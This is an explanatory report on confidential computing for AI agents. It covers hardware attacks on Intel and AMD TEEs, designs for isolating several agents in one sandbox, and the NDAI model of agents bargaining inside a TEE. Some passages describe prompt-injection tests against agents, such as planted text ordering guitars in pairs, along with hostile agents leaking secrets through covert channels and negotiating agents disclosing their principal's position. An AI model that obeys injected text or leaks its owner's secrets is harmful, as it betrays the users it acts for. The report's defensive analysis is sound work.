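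In 2025, Battering RAM exploited the lack of freshness protection on DDR4 servers. Keysight (2025) describes an interposer costing under $50 that made two addresses point to the same memory, letting an attacker restore old ciphertext or move it elsewhere. The attack gave plaintext access to SGX enclaves and allowed false attestation on SEV-SNP. DDR5's redesigned commands make this method impractical, but The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5.

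### Mior: starting a server without its access checks

AMD's access control depends on the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. A security co-processor on the chip fills in the table while the server starts, and Mior, an attack from a team at ETH Zurich, interferes during that step.

The attacker changes the routing inside the chip so that some of the co-processor's writes go to a device the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card because it can return the values it received, and they believe the co-processor reads its writes back to check them. Startup finishes without an error, but part of the real table stays blank, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor can then rewrite the rules about who owns which memory.

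According to The Hacker News, the team used this to switch on debugging for a confidential virtual machine, and read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on.

All the tests ran on one processor model, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135, so they show that the attack is reliable on that chip but not how many other models it affects. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable, but could not test them because they had no setup that let them change the BIOS on those servers.

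*Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, although it needs a plug-in device and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. A server's operator could easily arrange all of that without tampering with the memory modules. The researchers had to modify the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked, which AMD's threat model allows for because it treats the BIOS as untrusted. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December.

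More worryingly, other attacks had already broken the same table before Mior. *RMPocalypse* showed in 2025 that overwriting eight bytes during startup could compromise the whole table. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) then misled the co-processor by redirecting traffic inside the chip, gained read and write access to a victim's memory, and forged attestation reports. Mior is a separate flaw that AMD's fix for Fabricked didn't address.

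AMD released or scheduled fixes for Fabricked too, but the severity score it gave the flaw looks too low. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and counts only harm to integrity, even though Schlüter and colleagues report that an attacker could also read the victim's memory. A customer who sorts updates by score might install this fix late.

Hosts can also attack through information they legitimately supply at startup. The host gives the operating system tables that describe the hardware, and some contain small programs that the kernel runs. The Ritual developer's post describes BadAML, an attack in which such a program reads and writes a confidential virtual machine's private memory. The access checks don't stop it because the victim's own kernel runs the code. Measuring the tables reveals changes, provided the customer has the correct values for comparison.

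### Should TEEs resist physical attacks?

The makers' responses differ according to how an attacker gets in.

| Attack | Physical access needed? | Hardware | False attestation? | Makers' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Yes | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Yes | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Yes | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Yes, on SEV-SNP | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Yes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope; no fix planned by AMD |
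| DDRop (2026) | Yes, briefly | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes, on TDX | This type of attack was already out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | No | AMD SEV-SNP, some Zen 5 products | Yes | Firmware fix |
| Mior (2026) | No | AMD SEV-SNP, EPYC 9135 | Yes | Firmware fix |
| Skyfall (2026) | No | AMD SEV-SNP | None reported | Microcode fix |

The companies' published position is consistent. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declines to fix another attack that requires access to the motherboard, and refers to a table in its technical paper that sets out what SEV-SNP covers. There was also an engineering reason for excluding such attacks, since full freshness protection had kept the original SGX's protected memory far too small for most servers. AMD does make exceptions when a fix is feasible. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the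 security co-processor as outside the threat model, but lists mitigations that AMD released in December 2025.

Large cloud companies also guard their buildings well. The Ritual developer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get an interposer past these controls and fit it to the right server, probably with help from several people, any of whom might reveal the plan.

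The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing to exclude the operator, who owns the building and can therefore reach the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues point to rogue technicians, parts modified before delivery, and governments that compel access. DDRop needs only one short visit, so guards might miss it even if they would notice a longer operation. Chuang and colleagues add that some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. The operator of such a machine might be a stranger who keeps it at home and has a financial reason to attack it.

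The Ritual post quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer who worked on making the company's firmware verifiable, as calling excluding the operator a bad threat model. Glaze sees the purpose of TEEs as making it technically too difficult for anyone to force a cloud company to disclose customers' data.

The researchers and the companies mostly agree on what the attacks can do, but disagree about who should rely on TEEs. The companies have a reasonable argument about large clouds, since a shopping agent on one still gains protection from an intruder who takes over the hypervisor, if the operator has installed the fixes. The researchers have the better argument about unknown operators. A valid report from a stranger's server is now weak evidence, because the stranger can forge one with equipment that costs less than the server.

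Some operators have responded by checking where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe projects that accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, though its tools hadn't shipped when the Ritual post appeared. Such checks are needed because, according to the post, someone can download the firmware that Google uses for its confidential virtual machines, run it on a TDX machine in a basement, and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. But a customer who relies on an operator's statement is trusting that operator again, at least to guard the building.

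### What can someone do with one attestation key?

An extracted attestation key is most dangerous when several parties rely on the same sandbox. Suppose a shopping agent, a merchant's agent and a bank's agent will run together in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server. Each agent's owner requests an attestation report, checks it, and then sends a private key.

An operator who has extracted an attestation key doesn't need to run the sandbox. The operator can sign reports that contain the measurement the owners expect, a current platform version, each owner's fresh nonce and a public key that the operator controls. All three checks succeed, and the owners send their three private keys to an ordinary program that the operator can read. Comparing reports wouldn't help the owners, because the reports would match. The operator can therefore use a hardware attack on one machine to steal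 keys from everyone who trusted it, and can then use those keys anywhere.

With the key from one machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different machine as their own. An application appeared to run its language model on a protected GPU but ran it without any protection, so the operator could have read every prompt.

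Accepting only listed processors limits the damage from a stolen key, because an attacker can't use one chip's key to impersonate another chip. The list doesn't help if the key came from a listed chip. Revoking the key does help, but someone must first discover the theft, and a forged report looks the same as a real one.

Sharing a secret across machines creates a similar weakness, even with attestation intact. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX enclaves, protects those contracts with one master key that all its validating machines hold. TEE.fail extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to get the master key, without forging a report. A keystore that protected many agents' keys with one master key on every server would fail in the same way.

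The Ritual post therefore argues that adding operators makes wrong results easier to detect but secrets harder to protect. If five operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can reveal that the results differ even when the other four are dishonest, but a single dishonest operator can steal a payment key that all five hold. An agent's owner can limit the possible loss by giving the sandbox a separate key with low spending limits and never sending it the main key.

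### Do these attacks affect phones?

The results don't apply directly to phones. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday phones and laptops needn't worry about DDRop, which targets servers running TDX, SGX or SEV-SNP on DDR5. Mior and Fabricked attack how AMD servers set up a table that phones don't have. TEE.fail attacks memory encryption, which TrustZone doesn't provide.

That last difference doesn't make TrustZone safer against someone who can tap a phone's memory, since the traffic might not be encrypted at all. But phone memory is usually soldered next to the processor or on top of it, so an attacker can't simply plug a board in between. Keys in a separate security chip are even harder to reach. A phone is also normally in its owner's hands, and the likely physical attacker is a thief, who doesn't also control the operating system the way a cloud operator controls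 a hypervisor.

Phone TEEs have also had serious failures, but the Huawei and Samsung cases came from mistakes in keystore software, which the companies could fix with updates. For the phone with two agents, such a bug is a more realistic danger to the payment key than an interposer.

It is less clear whether interposer attacks work on Arm's CCA, which is meant for servers, because the interposer teams tested Intel and AMD machines. According to Wilke, CCA's memory encryption also lacks integrity and freshness protection, so attacks on the memory bus may well work there too. CCA servers have only just reached customers, so the absence of published attacks on them isn't yet much evidence that they are secure.

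## How can several agents share one protected sandbox?

A TEE protects agents from the host but not from one another, because they all share one boundary. If the owner of the phone in the earlier example moves both agents to a confidential virtual machine on a rented server, only the virtual machine's kernel stops the coding agent, and any poisoned tool it loads, from reaching the payment key.

A TEE also doesn't control what the code inside it sends out. *Sharing is caring* notes that the hardware protects a TEE's private memory but doesn't restrict or attest what passes through the memory the TEE shares with the host. The user must therefore trust every component with access to that shared memory not to leak anything. This is difficult with agents, because they write and run new code after the hardware has measured them.

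Designers can add boundaries between virtual machines, inside one virtual machine, or inside a single program. Following one message shows how these layouts differ. The shopping agent asks another company's price-comparison agent for running shoes under 120 euros that can reach the user's home by Friday. The request contains the user's address, which nobody else should learn.

### One confidential virtual machine per component

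Running each component in its own confidential virtual machine separates them most clearly, because the mechanism that keeps the host out also keeps the other components out. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) does this for phones and other edge devices, using Arm's CCA. The agent's program, the language model and any third-party apps each run in a separate realm, which is CCA's term for a confidential virtual machine.

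AgenTEE assumes that the companies supplying these components distrust one another and the device's operating system, but that the user trusts the device. It therefore mainly protects the companies' property, such as model weights and an agent's standing instructions to its model. The user types requests into an ordinary app outside the realms, so malware that controls the phone could read or change a request before it reaches the agent. This is a serious gap for a shopping agent that makes payments.

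The system starts as follows:

1. The host loads a public image, which contains no secrets, into a realm for each component.
2. Each realm opens a TLS connection to its owner and presents an attestation token signed by the Realm Management Monitor (RMM).
3. The owner checks the token and sends the secret parts, such as the model's weights or the agent's code.
4. The owners check the realms that theirs will work with, and those realms set up shared memory.
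5. The agent's realm signals that it is ready, and the ordinary app begins forwarding the user's requests.

The shared memory comes from an earlier system, *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025). Two realms can normally exchange data only through memory the host can read, so they have to encrypt every message. *CAEC* changes the RMM so that two realms can use the same protected pages if both agree. The shopping agent's realm creates a region, names the price agent's realm and sets what access that realm gets, for example read-only. The price agent's realm reserves a region of the same size and names the shopping agent's realm. The RMM connects them only if the two requests match. The price agent's realm can't pass its access on to a third realm, and the shopping agent's realm can withdraw it at any time.

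The names have to be hard to fake. Otherwise, a hostile host could wait until the owners had checked the price agent's realm, then shut it down and start a malicious realm in its place. The RMM gives every new realm a fresh identifier and includes it in the attestation token. The malicious realm would have a different identifier, so it couldn't connect.

The shopping agent sends the request for shoes by writing it in plaintext to the shared region. The price agent's realm keeps checking the region, reads the request and writes an acknowledgement. The host can delay this exchange but can't read the address.

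This method doesn't transfer easily to AMD servers. SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table records only one owner for each protected page, so two virtual machines can't share a page without new hardware. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, Intel TDX has no such hardware limit, but Intel would have to change the TDX module.

### Controlling where the data goes next

CAEC protects the address on its way to the price agent, but the price agent can then send it anywhere. *Sharing is caring* presents MICA, which extends CAEC to prevent this. Each realm gives the RMM a policy that lists its permitted channels and sets conditions for its partners, including which other realms they can communicate with. The realm can't change the policy afterwards. The RMM follows the channels from realm to realm and shuts down any new realm whose policy conflicts with the others.

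Only realms marked as gateways can communicate with the host. In the shoe example, neither agent would have network access, and a small gateway realm would fetch prices from approved sites. A hostile price agent could still read the address but would have no direct way to send it out. The phone's owner would have to trust the gateway, but not the much larger and less predictable code of the price agent.

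MICA can also produce one attestation report that covers all the connected realms and their policies. This partly solves the earlier problem of attesting a chain of agents, though only if all the agents run on the same machine.

If the gateway filters only by destination, the price agent could still hide the address in a search query to an approved shop, and anyone who can read that shop's logs could recover it. Stricter checks on the content of requests would make this harder but would also block some legitimate searches.

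### Compartments inside one confidential virtual machine

A separate virtual machine for each agent uses a lot of memory and starts slowly. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. Omega relies on privilege levels, a feature of SEV-SNP that lets software at a higher level restrict which memory pages the lower levels can access.

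A small monitor runs at the highest privilege level. The platform runs below it and includes an orchestrator that starts the agents and checks their requests. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, so the hardware prevents them from tampering with the platform. But the agents all share that level, and the hardware doesn't separate them from one another. The platform separates them by giving each agent its own page tables, much as an ordinary kernel separates processes.

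Omega's platform is built on Linux, so a kernel flaw could expose every agent. Omega reduces that risk by limiting agents to a short list of calls and denying them direct access to the network and disks.

The shopping agent sends its request for shoes using the call for messaging another agent. The orchestrator reads the A2A-format message and checks it against policies set by the agent's developer and the user. If the policies allow it, the orchestrator delivers the message through shared memory; otherwise, it returns an error. It also records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

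The orchestrator therefore sees the user's address, whereas in AgenTEE no software sits between the two agents. In exchange, Omega can enforce more detailed rules than MICA. A policy can restrict the arguments of a tool call, limit how often an agent makes the call, or require the user's approval.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of prompt injection. In one, the agent read planted text stating that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies and never with them. The researchers knew the attacks in advance and wrote a policy for each, which makes the result less impressive. One of the five defences also relied on the user to reject an altered payment.

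The attacks still disrupted the agents' work. Agents using OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B model made the correct tool call for 99% of tasks when not under attack. Under attack, the figure fell to 71% without policies and 81% with them.

The most important limitation is that Omega's prototype doesn't include the privilege levels, which are the hardware barrier between the agents and the platform. The tests, run on a real AMD server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, therefore provide evidence about Omega's speed and policies, but not about whether its isolation would withstand an attack. The researchers did use an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol, but the proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are genuine, an assumption that attacks such as Mior have since undermined.

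Other chips offer similar compartments, but in small numbers. *Sharing is caring* reports that Intel TDX has one controlling compartment and three others. Arm plans an equivalent for CCA, called planes. The other planes have to trust the controlling one, and the number of planes is fixed when the realm starts. A platform with a hundred agents would therefore probably still have to separate most of them in software.

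### Software compartments inside an enclave

Software can also confine a program without any hardware boundary between compartments. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) is an early example, built for services such as spam filtering and health analysis. It runs each untrusted module inside an Intel SGX enclave, which keeps the host out, and confines the module with a software sandbox called Native Client. Before a module starts, a verifier examines its instructions and rejects any that could reach outside the module's memory.

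If the price agent were a Ryoan module, the shopping agent's sandbox would encrypt the request and send it to the price agent's enclave. The user decides which modules can communicate. Modules can't request services directly from the operating system, because a module could use the number and size of its requests to leak secrets to the host.

Ryoan depends on a module processing each input only once and on clearing the module's memory between requests. Few agents could work under these restrictions. They suit a spam filter but not a shopping agent that remembers earlier searches and calls tools repeatedly.

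WebAssembly, a portable code format, is a newer technology for the same purpose. Each WebAssembly module has its own memory and can call only the functions provided by its runtime, the program that executes it. If both agents were modules in one enclave, the runtime could copy the request from one agent's memory to the other's. This would be fast, but a bug in the runtime could expose both agents. Agents also often need a browser and a shell, which are hard to run in WebAssembly, so it is more practical to confine individual tools this way than whole agents.

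NEAR AI's *Your Agent. Your Cloud* describes IronClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, as running in a TEE, with each tool in its own WebAssembly sandbox. IronClaw keeps credentials in an encrypted vault and adds them to a request only as it leaves for an approved address, so they never reach the language model. This is a sensible way to protect bearer tokens, though the company provides no measurements. The company's slogan of "zero trust assumptions" is wrong, since customers still have to trust the processor and the code inside the TEE.

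NEAR AI also offers OpenClaw itself in a TEE. OpenClaw has full access to its virtual machine there, so it is open to the email attacks described earlier.

### Sandboxes enforced by the host kernel

Many agents run without a TEE, in ordinary containers that the host's kernel isolates from each other. If the shopping agent and the price agent ran in containers on one machine, the request would normally pass through that kernel, and anyone who controlled the kernel could read the address.

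*Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Roblox, 2026) combines kernel controls with TEEs. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into the kernel, to redirect all of an agent's network traffic through a guard. Unlike an ordinary container system, it also runs each agent in its own confidential virtual machine and the guard in another.

The team's workshop slides, also titled *Grimlock* (2026), trace a message between agents on two servers. The shopping agent opens an ordinary connection to the price agent, and eBPF redirects it to the local guard. That guard sets up a TLS connection with the guard on the other server. Before any of the agent's data crosses, the guards compute a value that identifies this particular connection:

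cb = Exporter(TLS, label, ctx)

Here Exporter is a TLS function that derives a value from the connection's secret keys, and ctx contains a fresh nonce, the intended recipient and the permissions requested. The responding guard returns TEE evidence that includes a hash of cb. This is attestation after the handshake, which Sardar favours.

If a verifier accepts the evidence, it issues a short-lived "scope token" that specifies what the shopping agent can ask for. The receiving guard checks the token and passes the request to the price agent. The token is safer than a bearer token because a thief who copied it couldn't use it on another connection.

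Wu and colleagues report no measurements and omit two important details. They don't specify whether the eBPF programs run in the host's kernel, where a hostile operator could remove them, or in the agent's own virtual machine, where an agent that took over the guest kernel could remove them too. They also don't explain how the guard passes plaintext to the agent's virtual machine. If the guard uses memory the host can read, it would have to encrypt the request again.

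### Which adversaries does each layout stop?

The table assumes that the TEE hardware works as specified.

| Layout | Hostile host | Hostile neighbour | Misled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents in one ordinary confidential virtual machine | Can't read the agents' memory | Must defeat the guest kernel | No restriction |
| One virtual machine per component (AgenTEE, MICA) | Can't read the agents' memory | Must defeat the RMM | MICA limits where data can go |
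| Compartments in one virtual machine (Omega's design) | Can't read the agents' memory | Must defeat the Linux-based platform | Policies block some actions |
| Software compartments in an enclave (Ryoan) | Can't read the modules' memory | Must defeat the verifier or runtime | Limits where data can go |
| Ordinary containers | Can read everything | Must defeat the host's kernel | Limits files and network access |
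| Guarded virtual machines (Grimlock) | Can't read the agents' memory | Must defeat the virtual machine's hardware protection | Scope tokens limit requests to other agents |

Separate virtual machines protect best against a hostile neighbour because the code that separates them is comparatively small. CAEC added 1,825 lines to the RMM, an increase of about 6%, and MICA enlarged it by 7%. Omega's agents depend on the Linux kernel, which is far larger.

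However, agents in separate virtual machines have to verify one another. Forough and colleagues note that the security of agents in different TEEs also depends on each one correctly checking the others' attestation, identity and freshness. AgenTEE leaves these checks to the components' owners, who may make mistakes.

None of the layouts stops a misled agent from doing something harmful that its rules allow, such as buying the worse pair of shoes in the earlier example.

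### What does the separation cost?

Separate virtual machines are less practical when there are many agents or when agents start often. Bodea and colleagues measured startup times of about 18 seconds for a confidential virtual machine and about 0.1 seconds for an agent in Omega. They also cite a limit of roughly 500 confidential virtual machines per AMD server. The startup delay and the server limit matter little for two agents that run all day, but a great deal for a service that starts a new agent for each request.

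Omega used less than a tenth of the memory of a design with one confidential virtual machine per agent, and 1.54 GiB more than containers. The test agents were idle Python loops, so the comparison mostly measures the overhead of the virtual machines. If each agent ran a browser, Omega would probably reduce memory use by a smaller percentage.

Separate virtual machines can use less memory by sharing some of it. In the CAEC tests, three realms that each loaded their own copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model needed 7,800 MB in total. Sharing one copy reduced this by 44%, to 4,330 MB. With two realms and a much smaller model, sharing saved 17%.

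Sending messages without encryption is also more efficient. Abdollahi and colleagues found that CAEC used up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages through host memory. MICA, which sends data in much the same way, reduced message delay by a factor of only 2.5 to 14.5. The two teams compared their systems against different encryption and message formats, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the baseline.

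For agents that exchange short texts, message speed hardly matters because the language model takes much longer. In tests of AgenTEE, Abdollahi and colleagues compared two realms with two ordinary processes, using a chatbot, a travel planner and two small models. AgenTEE added less than 5.15% to the total time. With the smaller model, the chatbot's median response time rose from 93.45 to 98.25 seconds, of which 0.03 seconds was spent outside the model.

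Those response times are long because the models ran without a GPU on a Radxa Rock 5B, a cheap single-board computer. The board also lacks the CCA hardware, so a software framework called OpenCCA imitated its behaviour. The test can therefore estimate the slowdown but can't show that the isolation works. Part of the slowdown comes from virtual machines in general, since AgenTEE was at most 2.52% slower than two unprotected ones.

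Omega took 5% to 20% less time per step than separate confidential virtual machines. Its agents were on average 36% slower than agents in ordinary containers, but the containers had the advantage of a GPU without confidential computing. Checking a policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the model.

Attestation can take longer than the work itself. Omega took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 seconds to attest the model and 1.6 seconds to attest an agent, although it can reuse most of these results. MICA took 246 milliseconds to attest two realms together and 598 milliseconds for three. Its prototype uses a method that scales quadratically with the number of realms, so larger groups would need a more efficient one.

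### Leaks through timing and shared model caches

Agents that can't read each other's memory can still affect each other's speed. A hostile price agent could also send secrets to the host through a covert channel, a deliberate signal hidden in something not meant for communication. For example, it could run a long calculation to signal a 1 and a short one to signal a 0. The host could then reconstruct the user's address by timing the calculations.

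MICA closes some of these channels. When a realm has to hand control to the host, for instance after a memory fault, MICA can block the event or remove the information attached to it. It doesn't eliminate timing signals. Ryoan makes the length of a module's output depend only on the length of its input. It also limits signals based on running time to one per request, but an agent that handles thousands of requests could still leak a little with each one.

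A shared language model server can also leak information between agents through its response times. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The server can save time by reusing these results when two requests start with the same text. A hostile agent could then send guesses at another agent's text and measure the delay. An unusually fast response would suggest that another agent had recently sent the same text.

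Abdollahi and colleagues treat this cache as sensitive and cite work by Guanlong Wu and colleagues on how a shared cache can leak prompts. Putting the model in its own realm prevents other realms from reading the cache directly, but it doesn't hide differences in response time. Giving each agent a separate cache would close this timing channel, but it would use more memory and repeat computation. Omega's agents also share a model service, which processes their requests in batches, so one agent might still notice when the others are busy.

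Sharing model weights through CAEC is safer in this respect because each realm can keep its own KV cache. But the realms still read the same physical memory, and a hostile realm might be able to detect which parts another realm had just used. A model starts processing text by looking up each word or word fragment in a table, so such a leak could in principle reveal some of the text. CAEC, AgenTEE, MICA and Omega all exclude attacks of this kind from their threat models.

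### How many agents have researchers tested?

There is little evidence for realistic numbers of agents. AgenTEE's measurements covered two virtual machines, and CAEC's and MICA's covered two or three. MICA's largest agent demonstration connected four realms in an emulator with 3 GB of memory. One realm held the agent, and the others held the model, a content filter and the network gateway.

The only large-scale figure comes from a simulation by Bodea and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 agents making about a million requests on 64 servers, using 12 hours of request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and randomly assigned agent identities. For the slowest 1% of requests, scheduling delays were about 20 times shorter with Omega than with separate confidential virtual machines. This supports the case for faster startup, but the simulation did not test whether the agents could attack one another.

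None of these teams tested a large group of working agents with full hardware isolation on while some of the agents tried to break out. Until someone does, the safest compromise is probably to group agents by owner and by what they could lose. One person's coding agents could share a virtual machine, while a shopping agent, which can spend money, would have its own.

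## Can agents that distrust each other bargain inside a TEE?

Agents with opposed interests sometimes have to share a sandbox to trade. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a manufacturer a cheaper way to make batteries. The manufacturer won't pay before seeing the method, but once its engineers have seen it, they can use it without paying. The inventor may therefore say nothing, and both sides lose a deal that would have benefited them. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

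A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) helps an inventor only after someone has misused the invention, and the inventor must then discover the misuse, prove it and sue. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes that two AI agents negotiate inside a TEE that deletes everything if they fail to agree. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) had already simulated a marketplace in which language-model buyers inspect information and forget whatever they don't buy. *NDAI* adds hardware to enforce the forgetting.

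### The NDAI model step by step

The model is a game between one seller and one buyer. The idea has a value ω between 0 and 1, which only the seller knows at first. Without the buyer, the seller can get only a fraction of that value, α₀ω. The seller decides how much of the idea to disclose, ω̂, and the buyer decides whether to pay a price P. The payoffs are

seller: P + α₀(ω − ω̂)

buyer: ω̂ − P

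Without a TEE, the buyer does best by taking the disclosed part and paying nothing. The seller expects this and discloses nothing, so the seller gets α₀ω and the buyer gets zero.

With a TEE, the game runs as follows:

1. Both sides agree to delegate the negotiation to agents in the TEE. If either refuses, they are back in the game without one.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, which is the most the agent can pay.
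3. The seller gives its agent the idea, up to a value Φ, the most that the TEE can safely protect.
4. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
5. If both agents accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. If either exits, or time runs out, the TEE deletes the session.

The agents split the gains by a standard rule, Nash bargaining. Each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra value the deal creates. The seller's share of the disclosed value is therefore

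θ = (1 + α₀)/2

and the price is P = θω̂. The main theorem applies when the agents follow their instructions perfectly and ω is no greater than Φ. The seller then discloses everything, the buyer pays θω, and both do better than they would without the TEE.

### A worked example

In this example, 1 stands for €1 million. The battery method is worth €800,000 (0.8) if the manufacturer invests and €160,000 (0.16) to the inventor alone, so α₀ is 0.2 and θ is 0.6.

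| Situation | Inventor gets | Manufacturer gets |
|---|---|---|
| No TEE, inventor says nothing | €160,000 | €0 |
| No TEE, inventor discloses and manufacturer doesn't pay | €0 | €800,000 |
| TEE that can protect the whole idea | €480,000 | €320,000 |
| TEE that can protect only €500,000 | €360,000 | €200,000 |

In the last case, the inventor sells part of the idea for €300,000 and keeps the rest, which is worth €60,000 without the manufacturer. This works only if the idea can be divided, and a battery recipe, for example, may be worthless without its final step.

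The model also assumes that the buyer's agent can tell what the idea is worth. If the seller is offering software, the agent could run it inside the TEE. It can't test a battery there, so a dishonest seller might get paid for a convincing description of a method that doesn't work.

### What if the agents make mistakes?

Stephenson and colleagues next let the buyer's agent miss the correct price by a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −E and +E. The seller's agent rejects any offer that is too low, so half the deals fail. When the offer is too high, the budget limits the buyer's loss. In the example, the manufacturer would cap the budget at €600,000, the price of the most valuable idea possible. It would then gain on average as long as E was no more than €600,000, compared with €400,000 without a cap.

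At the largest errors the model considers, E = 2θ, the buyer's average payoff is

Π = (6 − 11θ)/24

This is positive only if θ is below 6/11, or about 0.545. That condition is strict, although Stephenson and colleagues call the mechanism surprisingly robust. In their model θ is never below 0.5, so the condition holds only if the inventor, acting alone, could get less than one eleventh of the idea's value. In the battery example, where θ is 0.6, the manufacturer would lose an average of €25,000 per negotiation.

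Real errors may also not be random. The agents read each other's messages, so the seller's agent could use prompt injection to push every offer up to the cap. The buyer should therefore set the cap at an amount it can afford to lose, and have ordinary code enforce it.

Agents can also give away their own side's position. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of negotiations between language-model agents, compared agents that received an explicit list of what to keep private with agents that had to work it out themselves. The list reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents supporting a legitimate request by leaking facts that nobody asked for. If the inventor's agent mentions that no other company is interested, the manufacturer's agent can lower its offer immediately, and deleting the session afterwards doesn't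 undo that. The owners may never notice, because an agreement doesn't prove that an agent represented its owner faithfully, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) concludes.

### What if someone can break the TEE?

The threshold Φ depends on whether theft would pay. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that any k of them would have to collude to rebuild it. If p_k is the chance that k colluding providers get caught and C is what each would then lose, theft doesn't pay as long as

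(1 − p_k)·ω/k ≤ p_k·C

which gives

Φ = k·C·p_k/(1 − p_k)

The paper estimates Φ for five providers, any three of which could rebuild the secret. It assumes that three colluders have a 4.4% chance of being caught and that each would then lose $7.5 billion, a figure based on the future profits of the whole confidential computing market. Under these assumptions, which the paper calls "somewhat ad hoc", Φ is about $1 billion.

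The formula is more useful than that figure because it shows how much the threshold depends on the operator. The 4.4% assumes conspiracies become much easier to detect as they grow. If each provider instead had an independent 0.5% chance of getting caught, Φ would fall to about $340 million. For a single TEE whose operator would lose €10,000 if caught, the same 0.5% gives a threshold of only about €50.

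Even these figures may be too high, because an employee who attacks the hardware doesn't stand to lose $7.5 billion, and providers that use the same chips can share the same flaw. Splitting the secret protects it only in storage, because the agents need to read the whole idea to negotiate. Cryptographic methods can run a model on split data, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token (a word or word fragment) for a seven-billion-parameter model. In practice, at least one TEE would have to hold the complete idea during the negotiation.

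### Do language models disclose more in a TEE?

The theorem assumes that the seller's agent will speak freely once it is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether language models do this. They had earlier added NDAI-style negotiations to the board game Diplomacy, expecting the models playing it to form stronger alliances. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker ones, perhaps because they didn't recognise that the environment was secure.

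In the new experiment, each model acted as an inventor's agent and replied to one message asking for the invention's full technical details. Its instructions included an explanation of the NDAI proposal and told it to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. In one of the four scenarios, the model was told that it was not in a TEE. In the other three it was told that it was, and in two of those it also had to call a tool, which reported that attestation had passed in one scenario and failed in the other.

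Bottazzi and Park tested ten models on ten inventions, with five runs per scenario, for 2,000 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the replies from 0 (contained no proprietary details) to 1 (contained all of them).

| Model | Told "no TEE" | Told "TEE" | TEE, check passes | TEE, check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
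| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Mentioning a TEE in an unverified sentence raised the models' average disclosure by almost half. Adding a check that passed changed the average little, because seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. After the check passed, at least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero. The experiment can't show whether those models distrusted the result or mishandled the tool call.

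All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can't reliably verify safety. Their other conclusion, that models reliably detect danger, is too strong, because GPT-5.2 still revealed 44% of the details after a failed check, and 59% when its instructions warned that messages might leak. An inventor who relied on it could give away much of the idea.

None of the experiments ran in a real TEE, and the attestation results were invented. This matters little for the research question, since a model sees only text either way. A bigger limitation is that only a single reply was scored. A careful negotiator might reveal an idea in stages, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate distrust.

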